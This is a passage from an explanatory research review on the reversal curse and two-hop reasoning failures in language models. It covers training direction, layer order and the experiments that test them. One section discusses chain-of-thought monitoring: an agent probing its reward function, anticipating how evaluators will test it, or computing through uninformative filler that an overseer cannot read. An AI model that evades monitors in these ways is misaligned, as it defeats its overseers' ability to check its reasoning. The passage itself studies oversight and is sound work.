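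Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from recalling related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. To find out whether the list had helped, Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model again named the right king. Over the full set of questions, this procedure recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

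The rule can accommodate this case if we add that a forward lookup may need more than the words in the question. A model has probably seen the list of kings many times in the same order, and the first nine names lead to the tenth. By writing those names out, the model can supply the text that usually comes before the answer. By the same reasoning, Allen-Zhu and Li's model with one biography per person might name Anya's employer if it first recited her biography up to that point, although they did not test this.

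Reasoning can also help when its text contains no facts. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised first-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the filler mattered. The researchers conclude that the model used the extra forward passes for computation that did not depend on the content of the text.

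Filler could not fully replace real reasoning. Its benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens on one set of questions and declined with longer text. There is also no evidence that filler helps with reversed facts, since these were ordinary questions about facts from unknown training text. But the result shows that writing can also help in ways the rule doesn't cover, since filler neither breaks a question into steps nor retrieves a useful fact.

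### Mistakes in the written steps

A model that uses its own writing as input can also be misled by errors in it. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the facts in its own reasoning one at a time, with access to web search. On one set of questions, reasoning that contained only correct facts led to the right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was wrong. On the other, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

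Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce more mistakes of every kind. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Gekhman and colleagues compared good and bad reasoning about the same question. In a simulation that kept only reasoning with verified facts, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second.

Models may also be able to get better at recalling facts by reasoning in writing. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added the phrase "think step-by-step" to factual questions for four models that already reason before answering. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, this raised the score by 1.1 points on one set of questions and 1.3 on another. The phrase did not help the same models with mathematics. Ma and Hewitt suggest that reinforcement learning had already taught the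 models to reason well about mathematics, but not about recalling facts. The improvement is small, and it is not evidence about reversal in particular.

### What overseers can infer

The failures on two-hop questions seem encouraging for people who hope to oversee AI agents by reading their chains of thought. A model that can't connect two simple facts without writing out its reasoning might also need to do so to form a complicated harmful plan.

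Balesni and colleagues warn against this inference. Their model connected Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with the creator of Scala without writing out any intermediate steps, so the complete failure on invented couples was a poor guide to what models can do in other conditions.

Harmful reasoning may also depend on different kinds of facts from those in two-hop questions, which test trivia stored in the weights. An agent looking for a flaw in its reward function, or working out how its evaluators will test it, may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, and models combine facts in the prompt far better than facts stored in the weights.

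A chain of thought can also be incomplete. Balesni and colleagues cite research showing that it does not always reflect what caused a model's answer. In the filler experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the model answered better after text that contained no reasoning, so an overseer who read that text would have learned nothing about the computation that improved the answer. However, that computation only helped the model recall simple facts, and the experiment did not test whether a model could plan something harmful this way.

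Balesni and colleagues recommend testing oversight directly instead of relying on two-hop questions. Agents would attempt harmful tasks while another model monitors their chains of thought. This would show whether an agent can complete the task without writing its intentions in a form the monitor can read.

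## Is the direction of training the cause?

The simplest explanation of the reversal curse is that next-token training teaches each fact only in the order the text states it. When the training text contains "Dorrit Payne works for Halvard Tools", training makes "Halvard Tools" more probable after "Dorrit Payne works for". The model never has to predict "Dorrit Payne" from "Halvard Tools", so training doesn't correct its errors in that direction. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that text in which a comes before b trains a model to estimate p(b | a), but doesn't ensure a good estimate of p(a | b).

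This does not settle the question, because both probabilities come from the same weights. A training step that raises one could also raise the other, depending on which weights it changes.

### A toy model with four words

Take a model that predicts the next word from the current word alone. Its weights form a matrix W with a column for each current word and a row for each possible next word. The entry W(B, A) is the score of B after A. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the scores in column A and divides each by their total:

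p(B | A) = exp W(B, A) / Σ exp W(C, A), where the sum runs over every word C.

If A is followed by B in the training text, the loss is −log p(B | A). This formula contains only the scores in column A, so a gradient step with learning rate η has these effects:

- It adds η × (1 − p(B | A)) to W(B, A).
- It subtracts η × p(C | A) from W(C, A) for every other word C.
- It leaves all the other columns unchanged.

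Suppose there are four words, every score starts at zero and η is 1. Each word then has a 25% probability after any other. The model trains once on "Dorrit Halvard" and once on "Halvard Corran", which are shortened versions of the facts about Dorrit's employer and its head office. The scores are now:

| Next word | After Dorrit | After Halvard | After Corran | After Ivo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorrit | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
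| Halvard | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Corran | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Ivo | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The first step raised the probability of Halvard after Dorrit from 25% to 48%. It did not change the probability of Dorrit after Halvard, because that score is in a different column. The second step changed Halvard's column, but in favour of Corran, so the probability of Dorrit after Halvard fell to 17%.

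The same matrix shows why two facts do not combine. The probability of Corran after Dorrit also fell to 17%, because the first step lowered every score in Dorrit's column except Halvard's. The second step did not change that column. Only text in which Corran directly follows Dorrit could raise Corran's score there.

Training on other people in both orders would not help either, because it would change only the columns for those people and their employers. No weight in this model represents the general rule that a statement about employment can be reversed.

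In a real network, each word is a vector, and words share weights instead of having their own columns. Suppose x and y are the vectors of two words and the score of y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of weights. A training step on "x y" adds roughly ηxyᵀ to Θ. If the vectors have length 1, this raises the score of y after x by about η and the score of x after y by about η(x·y)². For random vectors of 1,000 numbers, (x·y)² is typically around one thousandth. So training on "x y" also raises the reverse score, but only by a tiny amount unless the two words have similar vectors.

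### What the theorems prove

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, turned this reasoning into theorems. Their first model scores pairs of words with xᵀΘy, using fixed random vectors. It trains on all but one of its pairs in both orders and on the last pair in one order. The test is the missing order. If the vectors are long enough, then with high probability the following holds throughout training:

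(reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start) ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

The exponent ε can be arbitrarily close to zero, though smaller values require longer vectors. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a millionth of its starting value while the reverse loss stayed above 87% of its starting value. A related theorem is about the point when the training loss first falls below a chosen level, however low. If the vectors are long enough, the right word in the missing order can still have a probability below 2/m at that point, where m is the vocabulary size.

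These results also apply to fine-tuning a pretrained model, if the model initially gives the second word of each pair a probability between half and twice the chance level.

The second model is a one-layer transformer that reads sentences of three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. The proof relies on several simplifications:

- Each entity is a single token, and the weights start at zero.
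- The relation token does not attend to itself, so it can draw only on the first entity.
- Training adjusts the product of several weight matrices as if it were a single matrix.
- The vocabulary is large, and the learning rate lies within a certain range.

Under these assumptions, the prediction depends only on the first entity, and the transformer behaves much like the toy matrix. The probability of the right answer approaches 1 for sentences in the training data. For sentences that appear there only in reverse, the probability never rises above 1/M, the chance level for a vocabulary of M tokens, even though the training data includes other pairs in both orders.

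The theorem on chain of thought requires further assumptions about the dataset. If the model learns "A → B" and "B → C" in separate sentences, the probabilities it gives to B after A and to C after B both approach 1. But when asked for the indirect link from A, the model gives C a probability of at most 1/M. It can reach C if it writes B first. Zhu and colleagues attribute this failure to the intransitivity of the weights, and the reversal curse to their asymmetry.

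Real models have many layers, which the theorems do not cover. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a 24-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but averaged over ten runs it was no better than chance at reversing the 60 pairs. They also gave the model one entity and recorded the score of its partner. The scores were large in every direction the model had trained on and close to zero in the missing directions, as in the matrix.

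### Memories with a key and a value

The closest thing to such a matrix in a real transformer may be the MLP blocks, where most stored facts seem to sit. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each block as a large set of memories. A memory consists of two vectors, a key and a value. The block compares its input with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better:

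output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the input vector, the rows of K are the keys, the rows of V are the values, and f is a simple function that typically sets negative matches to zero. A lookup always runs from key to value. A memory whose key matches "Dorrit Payne works for" and whose value makes "Halvard" more likely does not help with a question that starts with Halvard Tools, because that input matches other keys. The network could form a second memory for the other direction, but next-token training on the original sentence does not reward this.

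Geva and colleagues tested this description on a 16-layer model with 4,096 memories per layer. For each of 160 keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly. Graduate students in language processing found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text about television shows. In the lower layers, the pattern was often just that the pieces ended in the same word.

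The researchers read each value by converting it into a ranking of possible next tokens. In one unusually clear case, the top token for a memory in the last layer was "line", and 84% of the 50 pieces of text that best matched its key continued with "line", as in "one ship of the line". In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next token in the text that best matched its key at most 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but too low to show that most memories work this way.

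Individual facts probably do not have their own memories. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual memory. Geva and colleagues did not test reversal. They showed that the parts of a transformer can store one-way links, but not that any particular fact is stored this way.

### Same facts, different training

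If the direction of training causes the reversal curse, then a model that has to predict the name from the description during training should be able to do so afterwards. Lv and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GLM on the name-first facts of Berglund and colleagues. GLM is a family of models that can train either by ordinary next-token prediction or by filling in a hidden stretch of text using the words on both sides.

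Llama does not normally support training by filling in blanks, so Lv and colleagues adapted it. They let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model to restore them. About half of the training steps still used next-token prediction, and at test time the model wrote from left to right as usual.

| Model | Training | Description from name | Name from description |
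|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Next token | 69% | 0% |
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Blanks | 72% | 88% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Next token | 72% | 0% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Blanks | 63% | 74% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | Next token | 67% | 0% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | Blanks and next token | 70% | 68% |
| Llama, 13 billion weights | Next token | 59% | 0% |
| Llama, 13 billion weights | Blanks and next token | 66% | 72% |

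The facts, the models and the questions were the same, so the training method must account for the difference. But training in the needed direction is not always enough. With description-first facts, the same method made neither model much better at giving the description for a name, although the adapted Llama gave the right description a higher probability than before. Lv and colleagues suggest that many descriptions can fit one person, which makes it hard for the models to produce a particular one.

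### Every order at once

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, argue that reversal is one case of a broader problem. The probability of a two-word text can be split up in two ways:

p(A, B) = p(A) × p(B | A) = p(B) × p(A | B)

The two products are equal by definition, but a model trained from left to right learns only the factors in the first. Its estimates of the factors in the second may therefore give a different product. The probability of a text of D tokens can be factored in D! ways, one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens. A model has the factorization curse if it assigns the text different probabilities under different orders.

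In principle, a left-to-right model could still work out p(A | B), because it is proportional to p(A) × p(B | A). But the model would have to calculate this product for every possible A. A reasoning model does something similar when it proposes names and checks each one, which takes many passes through the network.

The argument also applies to inverse search. Kitouni and colleagues give the example of a database of footballers that lists each name before the player's attributes. A model could memorise the whole database and still invent answers when asked for players with a given nationality and position, because it never had to predict a name from attributes.

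They compared several kinds of training on facts made of short strings of tokens, and on a 10,000-person version of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies:

| Training | Short strings, forward | Short strings, reverse | Birth date from name | Name from birth date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, with token-by-token reversed copies | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Blanks, random share of the text hidden | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

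The reversed copies fail because names contain several tokens. Reversing the order of the tokens turns the sentence about Dorrit Payne into "Tools Halvard for works Payne Dorrit". The model then learns to write her surname first, but a question requires her name in the normal order. Copies that keep each name intact solve the task with short strings, and similar copies may remedy the reversal curse in general.

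Hiding a fixed share of the text also worked poorly, with accuracy of 21% forward and 22% in reverse on the short strings. When the blanks are short, part of a long name usually remains visible, so the model seldom has to produce the whole name from the attributes. The successful method varied the hidden share from almost none of the text to almost all of it. The model learned slowly with this method, and its accuracy at producing names from birth dates kept rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

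Zhu and colleagues had warned that a loss treating both directions alike might teach a model to turn "John is tall" into "tall is John". Kitouni and colleagues tested for such mistakes with chains of three entities, A, B and C, joined by a relation that is not symmetric. The model trained with random blanks was always right when asked what comes before or after B. A model can therefore learn a fact in both directions without treating every relation as symmetric.

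The advantage was much smaller on real text. After training on Wikipedia passages, a model with 100 million weights scored 14% forward and 4.3% in reverse with next-token prediction, compared with 11% and 7.9% with random blanks. Mistral 7B reached 21% forward after fine-tuning, but its reverse score of 5.2% was about the same as before. Its correct reverse answers probably came from facts it had read in that order during pretraining.

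### Filling blanks on the wrong side

This explanation has a gap. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* examines models that generate text by repeatedly filling in blanks. If training hides "Dorrit Payne" in the sentence "Dorrit Payne works for Halvard Tools", the model learns to fill a blank to the left of Halvard Tools. But a reverse question, such as "Halvard Tools employs ____", puts the blank to the right, and learning to fill a blank on one side doesn't automatically help with the other.

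The paper explains the transfer with a one-layer model. Suppose the answer A belongs in a blank at position i, and the clue B is at position j. The clue adds this amount to the score of A:

α(i, j) × Y(A, B)

The matrix Y works like the toy matrix W, so Y(A, B) measures how strongly B suggests A. The attention weight α(i, j) determines how much of that information reaches the blank. Training with the name hidden raises Y(A, B). Next-token training on the same sentence does not change this entry. A reverse question uses the same entry, and the model can answer it if the blank also attends to a clue on its other side.

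This depends on how the model encodes position. Two common methods, RoPE and ALiBi, use position only to decide where to attend and do not change the information that attention retrieves. With ALiBi, the attention scores for clues on the left and on the right are perfectly correlated. With RoPE, the paper proves a positive average correlation, but only under a statistical assumption it calls an idealisation.

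To test the theory, the experimenters trained one-layer diffusion models and a one-layer next-token model on sequences containing a lower-case letter, its capital and filler. The lower-case letter always came before the capital. The diffusion models then had to fill in the lower-case letter from the capital, with the blank either before the capital, as in training (forward), or after it (reverse). The next-token model could only predict the later letter from the earlier one.

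| Model | Forward, 10 tokens | Reverse, 10 tokens | Forward, 20 tokens | Reverse, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 99.8% | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion, position added to each token's vector | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| Diffusion, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| Diffusion, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The three diffusion models rank as the theory predicts. LLaDA, a large diffusion model, showed a similar effect when it trained on facts about parents and children in one order. The probability of the right answer in the other order rose steadily but stayed below the probability in the trained order.

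So even the successful models learn the link from B to A directly, through training with blanks, rather than deriving it from the link from A to B. Their ability to use that link then transfers to cases where the blank is in a different position.

### Two directions, two entries

Coda-Forno and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by controlling which words a model had to predict. Their first method was standard fill-in-the-blank training, using a model that can attend to the words on both sides of a blank. Their second method used a left-to-right model but put a copy of the sentence with a blank before the full sentence: "____ works for Halvard Tools. Dorrit Payne works for Halvard Tools." The model has already read the employer's name when it has to predict "Dorrit Payne".

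In one version of the experiment, the first entity in each sentence was never hidden, but the models were still trained to fill in the relation and the second entity.

| Facts | Training with blanks | Next token, after a copy with blanks | First entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 entities and 20 relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of invented things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictitious celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

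These are accuracies on facts the models had seen in only one order. The last column shows that reading in both directions is not enough for reversal. The model must also practise predicting the entity the question will ask for. For the left-to-right model on the first set of facts, this practice was almost enough. The model that attended to both sides succeeded reliably only when training sometimes hid both entities.

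Coda-Forno and colleagues then checked whether the successful models stored each fact once, in a form that works in both directions. They compared activity in the MLP blocks just before the model answered a forward question with activity just before it answered the reverse question about the same fact, and the two patterns were far apart. In the model trained on copies with blanks, a simple classifier could not distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between a fact and an unrelated one. In the other model, the classifier mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same entity.

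Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. The evidence suggests this but does not prove it. The two questions have different answers, so the activity just before the answer would differ somewhat even if the fact were stored only once. The classifier also detects only linear patterns, and they acknowledge that a more complicated link could exist. Neither problem affects the result obtained when the first entity was never hidden.

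### Does the model know what the inverse means?

A model might also fail to reverse a fact because it doesn't know that "son of" is the inverse of "father of". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this from the order of the text. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented people. For some of them, the text stated family relations and friendships in both directions. For others, it stated each one in a single direction, such as "A is the father of B". That sentence allows two different tests:

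- "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but the question still runs from A to B.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the text but runs from B to A.

Accuracy peaked above 95% when questions used the inverse relation in the original order, but at only about 50% when they used the stated relation in reverse order. The pattern was the same for friendship, even though "friend" is its own inverse, so the model has no second word to learn. Reversed questions about friends were about as hard as reversed questions about fathers and sons. The order of the question therefore affects accuracy more than the meaning of the relation does.

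The 50% is still much higher than the near-zero scores in other experiments, possibly because the sentences in each paragraph came in random order. A paragraph might mention the son's job before it named his father, which would give the model some training in predicting the father from the son.

The models' success on inverse relations is weaker evidence that they understood those relations. A model could answer "Who is the son of A?" by naming whoever followed A in the training text, even if the word "son" had no effect on its answer. The one-layer transformer of Zhu, Huang and colleagues works this way, since its prediction depends only on the first entity.

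Zhu, Liu and colleagues also put facts about new people in the prompt and asked for the inverse. A pretrained GPT-2 got 6% right. Further training on up to 30,000 sets of invented relations raised this to 38%, and 50,000 sets raised it to 99%. The models had apparently learned a rule that applied to people they had never seen, although the researchers note that the models could have answered some of the questions by superficial matching.

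When the training text stated people's jobs in both orders, accuracy was nearly equal in both directions. A diffusion model's accuracy was also nearly equal in both directions for family relations and friendships. Both results fit the view that the direction of training causes the reversal curse.

### How much the account explains

The direction of training explains failures of reversal and inverse search well. Changing only the training method can raise reverse accuracy from 0% to about 70% or more, and removing practice at predicting the first entity brings it back to 0%. The explanation also fits Allen-Zhu and Li's control datasets, where models could find a name from attributes when the attributes came before the name in the training text.

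It is less clear why a large network doesn't learn reversal as a general rule. The toy matrix has no weight that could hold such a rule, but a 24-layer transformer might be able to hold one, since language models can reverse facts in the prompt. Models still failed to learn the rule after training on many facts in both orders. The theorems explain this failure only for one layer. A deeper network may also fail for another reason, such as representing an entity differently when reading it than when producing it.

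For two-hop questions, the account explains why learning two separate facts doesn't automatically connect them. But both steps run in the trained direction, so the direction of training alone doesn't prevent the model from chaining them. The toy matrix fails because it can do only one lookup, whereas a deeper network can use the result of one lookup to start another. Small transformers have learned to do this without writing out the intermediate step, after enough training on combining facts.

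For classification and comparison, the account works best when a question removes text that normally comes before the answer, as when a model can give a full birth date but not the year alone. It works less well for questions about whether someone was born in an even month. In the toy matrix, no training step would connect a held-out person's name with "yes" or "no", so accuracy should stay at 50%. Allen-Zhu and Li's models reached 95.3%, so they must have applied a rule to the stored month inside the network. The direction of training also can't explain why the same models ranked people by birth month far better than by the luckiness of their majors, since both questions go from the name to the attribute.

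## Is the order of lookups across the layers the cause?

Without a chain of thought, a model has to answer a two-hop question in a single pass through its layers, from lowest to highest. It must therefore find the bridge entity in a lower layer than the one that holds the second fact.

Suppose a model stores Dorrit Payne's employer, Halvard Tools, in layer 10 and the city of the company's head office, Corran, in layer 20. When asked which city her employer's head office is in, the model can look up "Halvard Tools" in layer 10 and use the name to look up "Corran" in layer 20. If the facts are in the opposite layers, the model doesn't have the company's name until layer 20, and the pass has already gone through layer 10. Writing the name down solves this problem, because the next pass starts again from the lowest layer.

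### Where the bridge entity appears

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, searched for the two lookups in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. They built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a prompt if the model still gave the right answer without "Imagine" or without "the performer of". They compared prompts that a model completed correctly with prompts that it got wrong even though it could state each fact separately.

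They read internal vectors with a method called Patchscopes. They copied a vector into a separate prompt that lists well-known names, each with a short description, and let the model continue the list. If the model described John Lennon, they concluded that the vector represented him.

The bridge entity was readable at the word "Imagine" (or its equivalent) in 41% to 78% of cases. The answer appeared at the last word of the prompt, in a higher layer on average. The last column of the table shows the results of a second experiment, described below.

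| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable, right answers | Bridge first readable, wrong answers | Answer first readable, right answers | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41–42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39–47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 56–66% |
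| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 62–63% |

If models fail because they find the bridge entity too late, it should appear in later layers when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Biran and colleagues report this as the general pattern, but the averages support it only weakly. When the answer was wrong, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in four models and slightly earlier in the other two.

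In the second experiment, called back-patching, the researchers copied a vector from a higher layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the vector at the same word in a lower layer. This let the models use their lower layers a second time. For 32% to 66% of the failed prompts, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the experiment, one that moved the vector at "Imagine" and one that moved it at the last word.

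These figures probably overstate how many failures come from layer order. A 32-layer model has almost 500 possible pairs of layers, and a prompt counted as repaired if any one of them worked, so some repairs may be luck. Back-patching also gives the model more layers of processing, so a repair may mean that the model needed a fact from the lower layers, or only that it needed more steps. For the remaining 34% to 68% of failures, no pair of layers helped.

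### Training far past memorisation

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied the same question in small transformers trained from scratch. Its eight-layer model learned 40,000 single facts about 2,000 symbolic entities, and two-hop questions that combined some of those facts. Zhang and colleagues later based their experiment on this design. In both experiments, 95% of the facts were also used in two-hop questions during training, and the other 5% appeared only as single facts.

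The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practised facts correctly. After roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these questions was almost perfect, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Its accuracy on questions that combined two unpractised facts did not improve even after 2 million steps.

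Wang and colleagues traced how the model found its answers by replacing one internal vector at a time with a vector from a slightly different question and checking whether the answer changed. In the trained model, the layers up to layer 5 looked up the bridge entity, and the layers above used that entity and the second relation to look up the answer. The second lookup developed during grokking, so before then the model had probably memorised the answers directly.

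This dataset has 7.2 two-hop questions for each practised fact, so a model that memorises everything has to store about 314,000 items. A model with two stages needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. Wang and colleagues argue that training eventually favours the solution that stores less, partly because it penalises large weights. As this explanation predicts, the improvement came sooner when there were more two-hop questions per fact, but not when the dataset grew and the ratio stayed the same. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data.

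The need for two copies would explain why the model can't use unpractised facts as the second step of a two-hop question. Training puts a copy of a fact in the upper layers only if some two-hop question uses it as the second step. Otherwise, the fact stays in the lower layers, where the model can recall it for a single-hop question but can't reach it after finding the bridge entity. Single facts don't spread upwards by themselves because, as Zhang and colleagues found, the lower layers already produce the answer to a single-hop question and the upper layers only convert it into output.

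If missing copies are the problem, giving both halves of the network the same facts should solve it. Wang and colleagues made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, and the model learned to combine unpractised facts too, though more slowly. With a similar design, Zhang and colleagues report 97% accuracy when only the second fact was unpractised and 84% when both were. These results are better evidence than back-patching that layer order is the cause, because nobody had to search for the layers that worked on each question.

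### Two lookups at the same time

The two lookups in a comparison can happen in either order. To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, and on comparisons with three possible answers, such as "younger", "older" and "the same age". The model again had to train far past memorisation, but this time it also succeeded with facts that no training comparison had used.

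In the trained model, the lower layers retrieved both values at the same time, each at its own entity's position, and the upper layers compared them. The model needs only one copy of each fact for this because all the lookups happen in the lower layers. It stores unpractised facts in the same place as practised ones and can use them in the same way.

Allen-Zhu and Li found almost the opposite with their synthetic biographies, where models ranked people's majors barely above chance unless they wrote the majors down. The two experiments differed in several ways:

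- Wang and colleagues trained on single facts and comparisons together from the start. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned the biographies first and the comparisons later, in fine-tuning.
- Wang and colleagues continued for many steps after the model had memorised its training data, which is much longer than fine-tuning normally lasts.
- Their attributes had 20 possible values, which gives 400 ordered pairs to learn. The 100 majors give 10,000.
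- Their entities and values were single tokens in a fixed format, whereas the biographies used full names in ordinary sentences.
- They held out 10% of the facts, so an entity missing from the age comparisons would usually appear in comparisons of other attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li held out half of the people entirely.

It isn't clear which of these differences matters most. The number of values probably has some effect, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models did much better on birth months, which form 144 pairs. Learning facts and comparisons together may matter more. A model that has to compare values while it is still storing them can store them in a form that suits comparison, while a fine-tuned model has to use the form in which they are already stored. The models also answered plain questions about the biographies far better when pretraining had included such questions.

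### Answers that appear before the bridge

The evidence for step-by-step lookups comes mostly from two-hop questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes to test longer chains in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, with real-world questions of up to four hops. It examined only questions that the models answered correctly and for which the models knew every fact.

On two-hop questions, Llama 3 followed the expected order. The bridge entity first became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity did at layer 5.6.

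Liu and colleagues conclude that the lower layers recall many related items at once, including possible answers, and that higher layers select among them. An answer that appears this early could also be a guess based on the wording of the question. For example, a model asked about a country's language might guess English before it has identified the country. Under either explanation, a model can reach the right answer to a long question without going through the steps in order.

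### Facts placed in chosen layers

Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested layer order directly on their 693 invented couples. They reasoned that if each fact ended up in a random layer, the fact about the marriage would be in a lower layer than the fact about the spouse's birthplace about half the time. The model should therefore answer about 50% of the two-hop questions correctly, but it did no better than guessing.

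Balesni and colleagues treat 50% as a minimum, because a model may store a fact in more than one place. If it keeps two copies of each fact in random layers, the lookups fail only when both copies of the second fact are below both copies of the first. That is one of six equally likely arrangements, so the model should be able to answer 83% of the questions.

This argument doesn't apply if training puts every new fact in the same few layers, as it did with the unpractised facts in the small transformers. Balesni and colleagues therefore also controlled where the facts went. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers, in three stages:

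1. It learned who is married to whom, with changes allowed only in layers 0 to 12.
2. It learned where the spouses were born, with changes allowed only in layers 12 to 24.
3. It learned from two-hop questions about the couples in the training group, with changes allowed in every layer.

They went through the stages twice to reduce forgetting. Without written steps, the model's accuracy on the other couples stayed at chance, and its loss on the correct answers fell slightly but stayed close to the chance level. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps. It could still do both to some extent, so forgetting alone is unlikely to explain a complete failure.

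Zhang and colleagues had more success when they retrained the upper layers of their small transformer on unpractised facts, with internal vectors as input instead of words and with no new two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues used ordinary text, so their upper layers may have learned to respond to the spouse's name in the question but not to the vector that the first lookup produces. If so, having the second fact in the right layer is necessary but not sufficient.

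### One new fact and one old one

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, taught OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, new facts that it had to combine with facts it already knew. In some cases the new fact came first in the chain of lookups. For example, the model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and had to say what language people in his city speak. In other cases the new fact came second, as when the model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

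The researchers ranked the possible answers by probability and recorded how many wrong ones came ahead of the right one. They repeated the training with some of the layers frozen, so that the new facts had to go into the others:

| Frozen layers | Wrong answers ahead, new fact first | Wrong answers ahead, new fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
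| All (no new training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly whether its first 24 layers or its last 8 were frozen, so either part of the network can store them. But it could use a fact as the first step only if the lower layers had stored it, and as the second step only if the upper layers had. This is the clearest evidence that layer order matters in a full-size language model. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also reports that models retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning both at the entity's name and just before the answer.

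The last column also shows that Zhang and colleagues' finding that the second fact has to be practised doesn't hold strictly for large pretrained models. OLMo ranked the right name near the top even though no two-hop training question can have used the new fact about Tokyo's mayor. A model that learns about Martin Odersky's imaginary parrot might therefore be able to name it when asked about the creator of Scala. However, the measure is lenient, since a score of 1.80 means that nearly two wrong names ranked ahead of the right one on average.

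These results make layer order a less likely explanation for the failure on invented couples. If ordinary fine-tuning stores new facts in both the lower and the upper layers, two new facts should each be available when needed. One remaining difference is that the bridge entities here were real cities, which appeared many times in OLMo's pretraining data, while the spouses were invented.

Feng and colleagues explain their results by "extractive structures", parts of the network that query a stored fact or process the result. They propose that a model develops these parts when its pretraining text states a consequence of a fact it has already stored, because using that fact helps it predict the text.

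To test this, they paired each city with an animal and invented two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models trained on the facts before their consequences, or on both mixed together, could later work out the consequences of new facts. Models trained on all the consequences first did much worse, although the training sentences were the same.

The researchers then took the weight changes from the stage in which one model learned the consequences and added them to another that had learned the same people with different cities. The average number of wrong animals ranked above the right one fell from 9.13 to 1.13. The added weights must have contained a reusable step from city to animal, because memorised answers would have been wrong for the new cities.

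On this account, a model can use a fact stored in the right layer only if other parts of the network can query it and process the result. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) makes a related distinction between active facts, which support further inferences, and inert facts, which a model can only recall. It found that how easily a simple linear method could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning was a better predictor of the fact's usefulness than whether the model could recall it.

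### Failures that involve no second fact

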